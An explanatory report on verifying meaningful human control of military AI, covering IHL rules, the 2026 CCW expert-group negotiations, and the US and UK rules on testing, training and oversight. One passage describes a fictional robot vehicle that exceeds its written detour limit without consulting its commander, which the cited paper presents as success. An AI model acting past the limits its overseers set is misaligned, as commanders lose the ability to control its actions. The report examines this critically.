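# Can Meaningful Human Oversight of Military AI Be Verified? Transparency and Operator Training as Evidence

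## What does it mean to verify human control of a military AI system?

Human control of military AI is the principle that a person should judge whether a particular use of force goes ahead, even when a machine finds the target, aims the weapon or fires it. Many governments say they follow this principle. Verifying that claim means using evidence, not just assurances, to check that a person actually made the judgement, knew enough to make it and had the power to refuse. This is harder than counting missiles, because part of the judgement happens in a person's head and the rest in headquarters that rarely admit outsiders.

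### The systems and the loop

An autonomous weapon system can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. A UN expert group in Geneva adopted a similar description in September 2026, which Aurel Sari analyzes phrase by phrase in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Israel's Harpy NG fits this description. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that waits over an area for a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) describes it searching for enemy radars for up to nine hours and attacking them without further action by its operators.

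A decision-support system only recommends, and a person must approve before anyone uses force. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) discusses several such systems, including the Gospel, which Israel's military has used in Gaza to propose buildings for bombing. Armed forces now use this kind of software in planning attacks, in targeting and in assessing the effects afterwards, according to *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a post on a blog that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) hosts.

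Soldiers and diplomats describe the person's place with the image of a loop. A human "in the loop" must act before the weapon fires. A human "on the loop" watches a weapon that fires by itself and can stop it. At least 30 countries had defensive systems of the supervised kind by 2015, on the count of Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, mostly to shoot down missiles and rockets that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a finer scale, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

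1. A person picks the target and starts the attack.
2. Software offers several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software picks the target and a person must approve it.
4. Software picks and attacks while a person watches, able to call it off.
5. Software picks and attacks within limits set beforehand, with nobody involved after launch.

Levels 1 to 3 all put a human in the loop, and decision-support systems belong at levels 2 and 3. But at level 3 the person may only press a button once. The term "in the loop" therefore identifies a person's position in the process without specifying what they do.

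### What the law asks someone to judge

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, sets three rules for attacks, and none of them works like a checklist.

Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, but a target's status can change. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers, then returns to purely civilian use. Someone has to judge whether the bus is a military objective at the moment of the strike.

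Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. In a footnote to *Killer Robots* (2013), the British NGO Article 36 points out that legal scholars and state institutions disagree about what to count on each side of this comparison, and that no one can explain in general when harm becomes excessive, so the person deciding has to make a moral judgement.

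The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, and to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. What is feasible depends on the time, intelligence and other weapons available, so this rule also requires someone to judge the situation.

In a 2025 submission to the UN, the ICRC concluded that machines may carry out technical tasks, but the duty to comply with the law falls on the people who use them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that commanders may come to treat a probability on a screen as if it were the legal assessment. A 2011 British doctrine note, which Article 36 quotes at length, read the law differently. It held that an aircraft firing based on data from its own sensors "would be entirely legal" if someone could show that its software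 assessed the legal principles properly. On that view, a checker needs to verify only the software, but if the ICRC is right, the checker must also find a person responsible for complying with the law.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 replied a month later that this promise meant almost nothing, because a human always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. It asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks. This would require operators and planners to have adequate information about the target area, why a person or system has suggested an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person would have to start the attack with a positive action, and those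 who assess the information and carry out the attack would have to be accountable for the outcome.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread more widely than its definition. In 2014 the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which made it unclear what humans were supposed to control.

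Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tried to define meaningful human control by looking at how forces already use weapons. They rejected a proposal from campaigners that a commander must have full awareness of the target area, arguing that no one has had that since the catapult. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers but still has meaningful control of the missile. Horowitz and Scharre's own standard requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions, that they have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, and that the weapon's designers and testers, together with those who train its operators, have made effective control possible. The standard includes training because someone who knows how a weapon behaves, and where it fails, can use it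 responsibly without seeing the target.

A year later, Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing for delegates in Geneva. They start from the premises that force applied by a machine without any human control is unacceptable, and that a human who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without awareness of what is going on, does not supply that control. They then call for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely action with a chance to intervene, and accountability. These requirements must hold before, during and after the use of force, and training belongs to the first stage. The demand for trained operators and understandable machines is therefore nearly as old as the phrase "meaningful human control". The UN talks have since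 moved to the wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November 2026 states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on the subject.

Amoroso and Tamburrini approach the standard by asking what the human is there to do, and they identify three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the person catches mistakes that a machine would make but a human would not, such as an image classifier's mistaking a turtle for a rifle. As an "accountability attractor", the person makes criminal responsibility possible, since a court needs someone who knew or intended what happened. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a decision about life and death traces back to a human intention. These roles require quite different evidence. Testing can show whether a reviewer catches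 errors. Records can show who held responsibility, though a court would still have to ask what that person knew. It is much less clear what would prove that a decision expressed someone's moral agency, and a force could score well on catching errors while its reviewers gave no thought to the people on the screen.

### The last operator, or somebody else?

Several writers who consider military practice think it is a mistake to verify human control by observing the operator, even though the points above suggest doing so.

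Merel Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, describes a routine mission, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound with GPS-guided bombs on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander vetted the target before take-off. The pilot has a file with coordinates and an estimate of civilian harm, flies to the release area, never sees the compound, and presses the switch when the computer suggests the moment. The pilot does not gather intelligence or do any legal analysis at any stage. Ekelhof thinks that control in a modern force is spread over many people at many stages, so debating whether this is meaningful control misses the point, and we should ask whether the organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions.

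Lena Trabucco, in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, extends the chain further back to include the developers who set the bounds of a system's behaviour and the planners who decide whether to use it in a city or a desert. Trabucco also criticises Article 36's list, arguing that the law already requires the information, that requiring a positive human action for every attack sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy worth having, and that accountability comes after the event and so doesn't change how the system behaves.

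*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, proposing to replace control with command. A commander states the purpose, limits and desired end of a mission, and the machine works out the rest, as a trusted subordinate would. In the paper's fictional example, a robot vehicle evacuating a wounded soldier has orders to consult the commander before any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour, the radio fails, and the vehicle goes ahead. The commander approves once the message gets through, and the paper presents this as the concept working. Someone verifying the system might be less comfortable, since the vehicle exceeded its written limit without consulting the commander. The example also involves no decision about whom to attack, which is where the legal difficulty lies.

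There is a good reply to all three. Roff and Moyes argue that the rule on precautions applies to those who plan or decide upon *an attack*, so orders from higher command cannot replace a judgement about the particular attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini object similarly to the Dutch government's view that human control at the planning stage was enough. Such control may be enough for a fixed target that planners know in advance, but not for a Harpy, because the enemy can move a radar next to a school in the hours after launch.

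These positions differ less than they seem to, because the law requires a judgement about each attack but doesn't require the person who presses the switch to make it. In the F-16 case the vetting staff made it, and the pilot could reasonably rely on them. A checker therefore first has to find out who in the chain was supposed to make the judgement. This is more pressing with decision-support software, which enters at the stage on which Ekelhof's pilot depends. If software nominated the compound and the vetting staff approved it out of habit, nobody made the judgement the pilot relied on.

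### Conditions and exercise

A checker who has found the right person must still ask whether that person was able to judge, and whether they did. The *conditions* of oversight are what a person needs in order to judge: a system that people can understand and stop, adequate information, enough time, the authority to refuse, and training. The *exercise* of oversight is the act of judging a particular target on a particular day.

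Horowitz and Scharre use a thought experiment that shows why the difference matters. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human fires every shot and controls nothing. For Horowitz and Scharre the missing ingredient is information. But one can go on to improve the room. Give the person a training course, a full file on every target, ten minutes to read it and written authority to decline. Every condition now holds, and the person may still press whenever the bulb lights, from tiredness, or because the bulb has been right every time so far. (Article 36's "positive action" was there all along.)

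The conditions for human judgement are easier to observe than the judgement itself because they last. An inspector can read the training syllabus, try the interface, look up who may refuse a strike, and calculate the number of recommendations per staff member in a shift. A colleague can check the same things a month later. An operator's judgement takes seconds or minutes and leaves a timestamped approval, which looks the same whether or not the operator thought about the decision.

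Human control is harder to verify when the system is more accurate. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and five are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything and a reviewer who catches every error will give the same answer on the 95 correct ones. Their records differ only on the other five, and a checker who does not know which recommendations were wrong cannot tell whether a rejection was correct.

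A missing condition is strong evidence that oversight failed, but the presence of every condition shows only that oversight could have happened. Trabucco imagines an operator who has fifteen seconds to authorise a strike on a moving vehicle before it reaches a residential area. Even without knowing what the operator was thinking, a checker can doubt that fifteen seconds were enough to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

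Some conditions are also harder to verify than they seem on paper. Trabucco notes that an operator may respond differently to a display reading "95 percent enemy" than to one that stresses the 5 percent chance of a mistake, though the information is identical. The review time specified in a manual may bear no relation to the time an operator has on a busy night.

### Who does the checking

How much of this anyone can see depends on who is looking, and the possible checkers fall into three groups.

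The armed force using the system has the best chance of learning how operators exercise control, because its commanders, lawyers and inspectors can enter the operations room, read the logs and question the operator the same evening. But it is also assessing its own conduct, and it may change the standards it applies. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that the US directive on autonomous weapons, as it stood when they wrote, set careful limits but let senior officials waive them, so a weapon could fail a legal review one year and pass it later because the policy had changed.

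Domestic outsiders, such as legislators, courts, auditors and investigators, have some independence but much less access than insiders. Article 36 reported in 2013 that the British government did not publish its legal reviews of weapons, kept its rules of engagement confidential, and would not commit to telling parliament before it deployed an autonomous weapon. An outsider in that position can check hardly any of the conditions for human control, let alone whether humans exercise it.

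Other states see the least of how a system is controlled and have the most reason to doubt what they are told. Amoroso and Tamburrini want any treaty to include transparency obligations and verification procedures. Their treaty would by default require one of the two highest levels of control on the five-step scale, and a state that wanted an exception would have to notify the others and justify it. Foreign governments would then know what the state had declared, but not whether an operator at level 3 had read the file before pressing the button.

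## What do the international texts ask of operators and of the machine?

Verifying human oversight requires a standard to check against, and the closest thing to a shared one comes from talks in Geneva. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons, have been drafting rules on autonomous weapons through a Group of Governmental Experts. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, as Sari recounts for EJIL: Talk!. The elements are not a treaty, though states could later use them to draft one, or something weaker. Because the group works by consensus, one delegation can hold up agreement over a single word.

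### The drafts and the record

The elements came from a draft that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised repeatedly. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains the wording on which the group had provisionally agreed by then. (GGE is the expert group, and LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems.) New versions followed over the summer. On the morning of Thursday 3 September the chair issued a revised draft, and delegates went through it paragraph by paragraph that afternoon. Negotiations continued that evening and through Friday, when the group adopted the elements, so the adopted clauses may differ from Thursday's draft. The clause on legal reviews of new weapons moved from paragraph 39 on Wednesday to 38 on Thursday and 37 on Friday, so it is safer to identify clauses by subject than by number.

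The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a series of transcripts of the debate, produced by speech-recognition software. The UN warns that they are not official records or documents. The software writes "LAWS" as "laws" and sometimes as "loss", often drops the letters of sub-paragraphs, and transcribed some speeches from an interpreter's translation. The delegations' positions are clear enough, but no argument should depend on a single word of a transcript.

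Paragraph 25 of the adopted report covers autonomous weapon systems that are capable of killing. Before adoption, the chair stated for the record that coverage depends on a system's capability, regardless of its designers' purpose. Decision-support systems such as the Gospel are not covered, because a person has to approve each target. But Sari points out that in a networked force, a sensor may detect a target, an analytical engine may process the data and a weapon may act on the output, and together these could count as one autonomous weapon system. The same targeting software could therefore be covered or not, depending on what a force connects it to.

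### Clause by clause

| Subject | December 2025 | Draft of 3 September 2026 | Force | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and limits | States ensure that these "are understood" | States ensure that these "can be understood" | Should | Users correctly say what the weapon will do, and where it fails, in cases new to them |
| Testing | Includes realistic simulations | Kept, with the wording on simulations in dispute | Should | Test reports that give conditions and failures, and compare the test setting with the place of use |
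| Training | For operators and the chain of command | Kept | Should | Syllabus and attendance, plus results from exercises in which the system fails |
| Interfaces | "Understandable human-machine interfaces" | Not in dispute | Should | Trials in which users say what the system is doing and will do next |
| Automation bias | Prevent and mitigate "as much as possible" | Kept, with the qualifier on its way out | Should | The share of known machine errors that users catch |
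| Predictability | Word absent, but effects "adequately anticipated" | "Predictable" | Should | Forecasts written before trials, set against the results |
| Reliability | Word absent | "Adequately reliable" | Should | A failure rate, with the number and kind of trials |
| Traceability | Word absent | "Traceable" | Should | A past engagement reconstructed from stored data |
| Explainability | Word absent | Removed that morning | None | If restored: explanations that let users foresee the system's output in a new case |
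| Individual accountability | States ensure it | Kept | Must | Records of who authorised each use, and what they knew |

Provisions on what operators know and how the machine behaves all use "should", while "must" is reserved for what states accept the law already requires of them. The American delegation described this as its rule in Thursday's afternoon session, according to the United Nations transcript. The day before, Ukraine had argued that measures against bias belong among the precautions in attack, and that those clauses also needed "must" because precautions are a duty. Russia wanted weaker wording, under which states would only be "encouraged" to provide interfaces, guidance and training. Switzerland, Ireland and Sweden opposed this, and the chair left the point open.

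The clauses on human control had a similar weakness. Thursday's draft included the words "as feasible" in the paragraph on what to consider when exercising human judgement. Sri Lanka objected that this would turn a legal duty into an operational preference, because a force in heavy fighting could call human judgement unfeasible. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots feared that states would treat the listed control measures as optional.

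A force that trained nobody would therefore be ignoring a recommendation, but it might still break the law in another way. The December draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be "anticipated and limited, as required by IHL", and a commander who does not know how the weapon behaves can hardly anticipate its effects. The ICRC relies on this link when it says that the prohibition and the clause on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability together implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

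Israel wanted the word "anticipated" deleted. It argued that the law requires reasonable efforts to assess expected harm using the information available before an attack, and does not make foreseeable effects a separate condition for using a weapon. Israel is right that unexpected events, which are common in battle, don't make an attack unlawful in hindsight. But a commander's estimate of civilian harm needs some basis, and when a weapon chooses its own target, much of that basis is knowledge of how the weapon chooses. So even on Israel's reading, a checker could ask what the estimate was based on.

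### Testing, training and bias

Delegates agreed that forces should test these weapons but disagreed about the word "realistic". The chair had worded the clause around simulations to keep forces from testing weapons on the battlefield, and Brazil warned against any change that might suggest testing in real operations. Ireland replied that purely virtual simulations would not show how a system performs in changing conditions. The ICRC proposed, as a compromise, that simulations represent the expected operating environment as far as feasible. Britain doubted that every weapon needs simulation, if a force can establish its performance in another way.

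The disagreement matters because a test result is weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in a place unlike the test setting. Mexico said that tests should reproduce the unpredictability of combat, which is what designed tests do worst. A checker who receives a good test report would want to know where the force intends to use the weapon and whether anyone has compared that place with the test setting.

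The December draft has two clauses on training. One calls for guidance, training and instructions for operators and for those in the responsible chain of command. The other calls on states to train personnel to understand both their instructions and what the autonomous functions can and cannot do "in the anticipated circumstances of their use". Neither sets a number of hours, a pass mark or a date for refresher courses, so a state could meet both with a one-day course or a six-month one.

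The delegations also disagreed about whom to train. The chair wanted to cover people "in control" of the system, who may not belong to the ordinary chain of command. Israel asked to delete the "in", partly because the word might reopen the wider debate about human control. Britain preferred the usual phrase "command and control", with the operators named separately. The wording matters in practice because a training record that covered only the person operating the system would leave out people like the vetting staff on whom Ekelhof's F-16 pilot relied.

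Automation bias has its own paragraph. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine does not flag. The United States called it fundamentally a personnel problem and wanted to move the paragraph next to the measures on responsibility. That seems right about the cause, though interfaces and workload can make the problem worse. On Thursday the British, American and other delegations questioned the words "as feasible", which had replaced "as much as possible", until the chair agreed to drop any qualifier and leave the rest of the paragraph for later.

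The clause on automation bias is odd in this text because the bias does most damage where a person reviews a machine's recommendations one by one, and paragraph 25 mostly doesn't cover systems of that kind. With a weapon that selects its own targets, the bias has to affect the decision to use the weapon or the supervision of it. For instance, a commander might trust the weapon in a town because it worked in a desert, or a supervisor who could call off an attack might not do so. The clause includes no measure of the bias. The most direct evidence would come from planted errors, which are wrong outputs that an examiner inserts to see how many the user catches.

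### From "understood" to "can be understood"

Under the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". On 3 September this wording was changed to "can be understood". According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, the chair explained that it is difficult to ensure that someone has understood something, but a state can ensure that it is understandable.

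The change from "are understood" to "can be understood" is probably the most important edit of the week for verification. The first wording describes the people, so checking it would mean questioning the operators and commanders who use the weapon, and doing so again when the staff or the software changed. Because the new wording describes the weapon and its documents, a state could satisfy it by showing that some well-prepared group of users once understood the system. The edit moves the clause further from exercise towards conditions, which makes the requirement easier to check but a successful check less informative.

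The United States made a more basic objection, telling the group that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon system and that the clause had to connect to actual rules. This objection has some merit, because a pilot has to know enough about a missile to apply the rules on attack, but that requires much less than knowing how its guidance software works.

But the American counter-proposal kept more of the clause than the objection suggests. Under it, states "should, as appropriate" ensure, by testing a weapon's reliability, that its capabilities and limits can be understood and that it can be used in compliance with the IHL rules on attack. Pakistan and Ireland were open to linking the clause to compliance in this way. Switzerland was too, but cautioned that a "should" clause may also serve other purposes.

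Linking the understanding required of operators to the rules on attack might make it easier to check. Whether operators understand a weapon is an open-ended question, but an examiner can ask an operator whether the weapon will tell a particular radar from a particular ambulance, and what else its warhead will hit, and then mark the answers. The drawback is that anything not tied to a specific rule drops out, and the American text also left out the separate lines on training and on traceability.

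### Four technical words

The longest argument was over predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. None of the four words appears in the December draft, but they were back by the summer. Pakistan gave the fullest defence of them on 2 September.

Pakistan's argument starts from the draft's requirement that a person determine, from the anticipated effects, that a particular use of the weapon will comply with IHL. Nobody can do that unless the system's behaviour can be anticipated (predictability), and the forecast is of little use unless the system goes on behaving that way (reliability). Later paragraphs of the draft require individual accountability and effective investigation, and Pakistan held that neither is possible after the event without traceability and explainability. It called the four concepts "load-bearing" because without them the clauses on human judgement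 no longer connect to the clauses on accountability. The ICRC agreed and called them "bridging concepts".

Russia answered that it still did not know what the terms meant or how anyone would apply them, and could not accept them without definitions, though it offered to help write some. India would work on "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", because they have no common interpretation and it could not foresee their consequences for weapon design. The United Arab Emirates also found no agreed technical or legal definition. Israel objected that nobody had shown how explainability or traceability relates to compliance with the law.

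Definitions do exist, and Nottingham University read out a set on the Thursday:

- Traceability means recording, keeping and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour.
- Reliability is the probability that it functions correctly and has the anticipated effects.
- Predictability means reliably anticipating what it will do under foreseeable conditions of use.
- Explainability means understanding its inputs, outputs and behaviour under those conditions.

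In the United Nations transcript of Wednesday afternoon, the British delegation said that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning, though engineers use them widely. To engineers, "traceable" usually means that one can track and reconstruct the system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the decision logic behind its outputs, not that one can trace a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker, as a lawyer might assume. Since that comes close to explainability, Britain suggested keeping only that word.

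The chair did the reverse. Thursday's draft kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable", which Chile, Peru, Pakistan and others regretted. How much was lost depends on the definition of traceability. Britain's definition includes the decision logic, so under it the draft still covers a good part of explainability. Under Nottingham's it does not, because a force could store every input and output of a neural network and still have no idea why the network mistook a tractor for a missile launcher. An inspector would therefore ask for reasons under the British definition but accept logs under Nottingham's. Russia's complaint has some force even though definitions are available, because the experts' definitions differ on what an inspector should require.

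Pakistan's case also seems stronger for some of the terms than for others. It is hard to rebut on predictability. Switzerland asked how a force could assess collateral damage without being able to predict the effects of its own weapon, and neither Israel nor the United States proposed using weapons without any forecast. The case for traceability is nearly as strong. Investigators can question a person who picked a target and read the orders, but if the weapon picked the target, the orders show only who launched it and within what limits. Any further record would have to be in the machine's data. The case for explainability seems weaker. An explanation would help investigators too, but someone can be held responsible for launching a weapon into a crowded district even if nobody can explain why it chose its target there.

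Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed a way to avoid the argument over wording. It said the draft already covered most of the substance elsewhere: predictability in the prohibition on effects that cannot be anticipated, reliability in the clauses on testing and bias, and explainability in the demand for understanding. Only traceability was not properly covered, so Utrecht wanted to add a sentence to the paragraph on internal investigations saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, sufficient to review how the weapon functioned. This may have been the easiest to verify of everything discussed that week, since a checker can confirm that a log exists and try to reconstruct an engagement from it.

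On Thursday afternoon the United States still preferred to delete the whole sub-paragraph on reliability, predictability and traceability, and Israel supported the deletion. Ireland, Austria, Panama, Belgium and Switzerland wanted to keep it, reworded if necessary. The chair set the sub-paragraph aside for further work.

### How predictable is "adequately" predictable?

Several states would accept the words with a qualifier. The summer version of the clause called for functions that were "adequately predictable and reliable". In August the chair suggested removing "adequately" as ambiguous, and Turkey immediately objected. Its delegate said that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for a learning system, and that the clause could be read literally as requiring a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, human-operated or not. France similarly said that full explainability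 may be neither possible nor necessary where a weapon relies on machine learning. Singapore and Japan also wanted a qualifier. Pakistan, the strongest defender of the four words, said that it was not seeking absolute predictability and would consider a qualifier.

By Thursday "adequately" was back in front of "reliable" but not in front of "predictable", and Turkey asked for that as well.

Both sides have a point. Checking weapons against a standard that none can meet is pointless because they all fail, but a standard of adequacy lets a state decide for itself what is adequate unless someone supplies a threshold. Suppose a state defines an adequately reliable weapon as one that engages the wrong object less than once in 100 attacks. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 trials. The force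 would therefore need about 300 trials without a failure to support its claim with 95% confidence. For a limit of one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000. The trials would also have to resemble the weapon's real use, so the dispute about realistic simulations applies here too.

No draft contains such a figure, and one number could hardly suit both a missile-defence gun at sea and a loitering munition over a town. Australia came closest to defining the adverb. It wanted systems to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep the weapon's functioning and effects within the law. On that reading, a checker would start with the decision a commander has to make, identify what the commander needs to know about the weapon to decide, and then look for test results that provide that knowledge. A state could still dispute how much is enough, but it would have to do so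 for a particular use of the weapon.

### What the November conference decided

The elements went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. The ICRC had urged states to treat them as a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty in 2027, though it wanted that treaty to go further. It asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The second rule would make checking easier, because an inspector could compare a weapon's list of target types with it before launch, whereas a case like the ICRC's civilian bus requires a judgement at the time of the attack.

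Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 governments in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The 128 parties could not agree on a mandate for such negotiations (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

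The conference told the expert group to keep drafting until 2028. It did not decide whether the result will be binding and left the group to make a recommendation on that, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The group may find it hard to agree on one. The United Nations transcript of that Friday records that, hours before the September adoption, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations and that each "must" only restates duties a state already has. Turkey added that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a legally binding instrument.

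## What do national militaries require, and how do they check themselves?

The Geneva texts let states decide what is adequate, so anyone checking a particular weapon must consult the rules of the military that owns it. The United States and Britain both publish such rules. The American rules cover only weapons and require named officials to approve them at set stages, while the British rules cover almost all military AI but leave more decisions to the people who run each project.

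### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced the 2012 version. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and commentators keep citing a human-in-the-loop rule that doesn't exist.

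The directive has used the word "appropriate" since 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify the old text. The wording is vague because different weapons call for different amounts of judgement. But a checker cannot tell from the directive alone what standard applies to a given weapon, and has to ask the officials who approved the weapon what they considered appropriate.

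Other clauses are more concrete:

- Testing must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
- Trained operators must find the interface readily understandable. It must show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
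- Each military service must certify that it has trained its operators to exercise judgement. It must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions.
- Designers must use technologies and data sources that are, to an appropriate degree, "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

The training clause sets no passing score, so a certificate proves little more than that a course took place. The transparency clause is surprising because the American delegation in Geneva wanted to delete the sub-paragraph on reliability, predictability and traceability. Yet the Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, include "reliable" and "traceable". The US government may accept this wording in its directive but resist it in Geneva because it can amend or waive the directive.

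A White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. In July, Tan (2026) had argued for a more modest update of the definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Yearly revision would keep the rules closer to the technology, but two similar weapons approved a year apart might have met different standards. A checker would therefore need to know which version of the directive governed each approval.

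### Which weapons reach the senior officials

Under the 2023 text, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

1. semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
2. supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that target objects, not people;
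3. supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
4. weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most for human oversight. Such a weapon may find, rank and suggest possible targets, as long as the operator decides which to engage. An operator who approves every suggestion still counts as deciding. Software that recommends targets but is not part of a weapon system falls outside the directive. The senior officials therefore do not have to review decision-support systems, even though automation bias is most harmful there. CSIS discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

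The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". As worded, the waiver covers only that review. Other parts of the directive require testing the weapon, training its operators and conducting a legal review, so a weapon that skips the senior review should still have a file that someone could inspect.

Outsiders have had trouble finding out whether the review is ever used. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo it, Breaking Defense reported in 2023. Breaking Defense noted that this could mean either that nobody had proposed a weapon with the combination of autonomy and lethality that requires review, or that every such weapon had received a waiver. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous.

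### The British policy

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is Part 1 of Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). It covers target-recognition software, decision-support tools and language models that help with personnel work, so it would also cover a British equivalent of the Gospel. The policy uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

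One of the ministry's five principles is that relevant people "must" appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. This is close to the phrase "are understood", which the Geneva draft dropped in September. But the ministry concedes that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision. It judges a system by how well it performs, so it relies on testing to establish the overall risk. That makes sense for an official deciding whether to field the system, but it is less help to an operator judging a single recommendation. An operator who knows that 5% of recommendations are wrong still doesn't know whether a particular one is.

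Each project must identify everyone who deals with the system and work out what each group needs to understand. An operator might need to know that the software fails in fog, while a lawyer might need to know how often it confuses military and civilian lorries. Where the AI advises an operator, the project should also identify the operator's other sources of information, to see how much influence the advice has. Someone verifying human oversight could use this provision, because an operator with no other source has little to check a recommendation against.

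The ministry is more specific than the Pentagon about training. Users should learn to "calibrate their trust", which means relying on the system where it is reliable and doubting it elsewhere. The ministry calls it essential that training include unusual cases that strain both operator and machine and force people to fall back on other ways of working. The firm requirement is simply that staff must be trained and supervised until they are competent. In 2024 the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI roles, so leaders in each organisation had to decide what competent meant. The cover note describes the policy as in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

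### One weapon, from design to fielding

A loitering munition could patrol a ten-kilometre square for two hours and attack any vehicle that its camera software classifies as a mobile missile launcher, without anyone approving the individual attack.

| Gate | Who signs in the United States | What they see | British counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The service developing the weapon, with advice from a working group if it asks | The intended use, set against the four exemptions | The project rates its ethical risk, which determines who must approve it |
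| Before development | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review | For the highest risks, the second permanent under secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Operational testing | The Pentagon's test director approves the plan, if the weapon is on the director's oversight list | Plans for trials in realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures | A separate team verifies the software on data kept apart from the training data |
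| Training | The service certifies the operators | Training in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and tactics | Leaders ensure that staff are competent |
| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Test results, the full legal review, and a demonstration that the interface and training allow human judgement | The receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer must understand and accept the risk |

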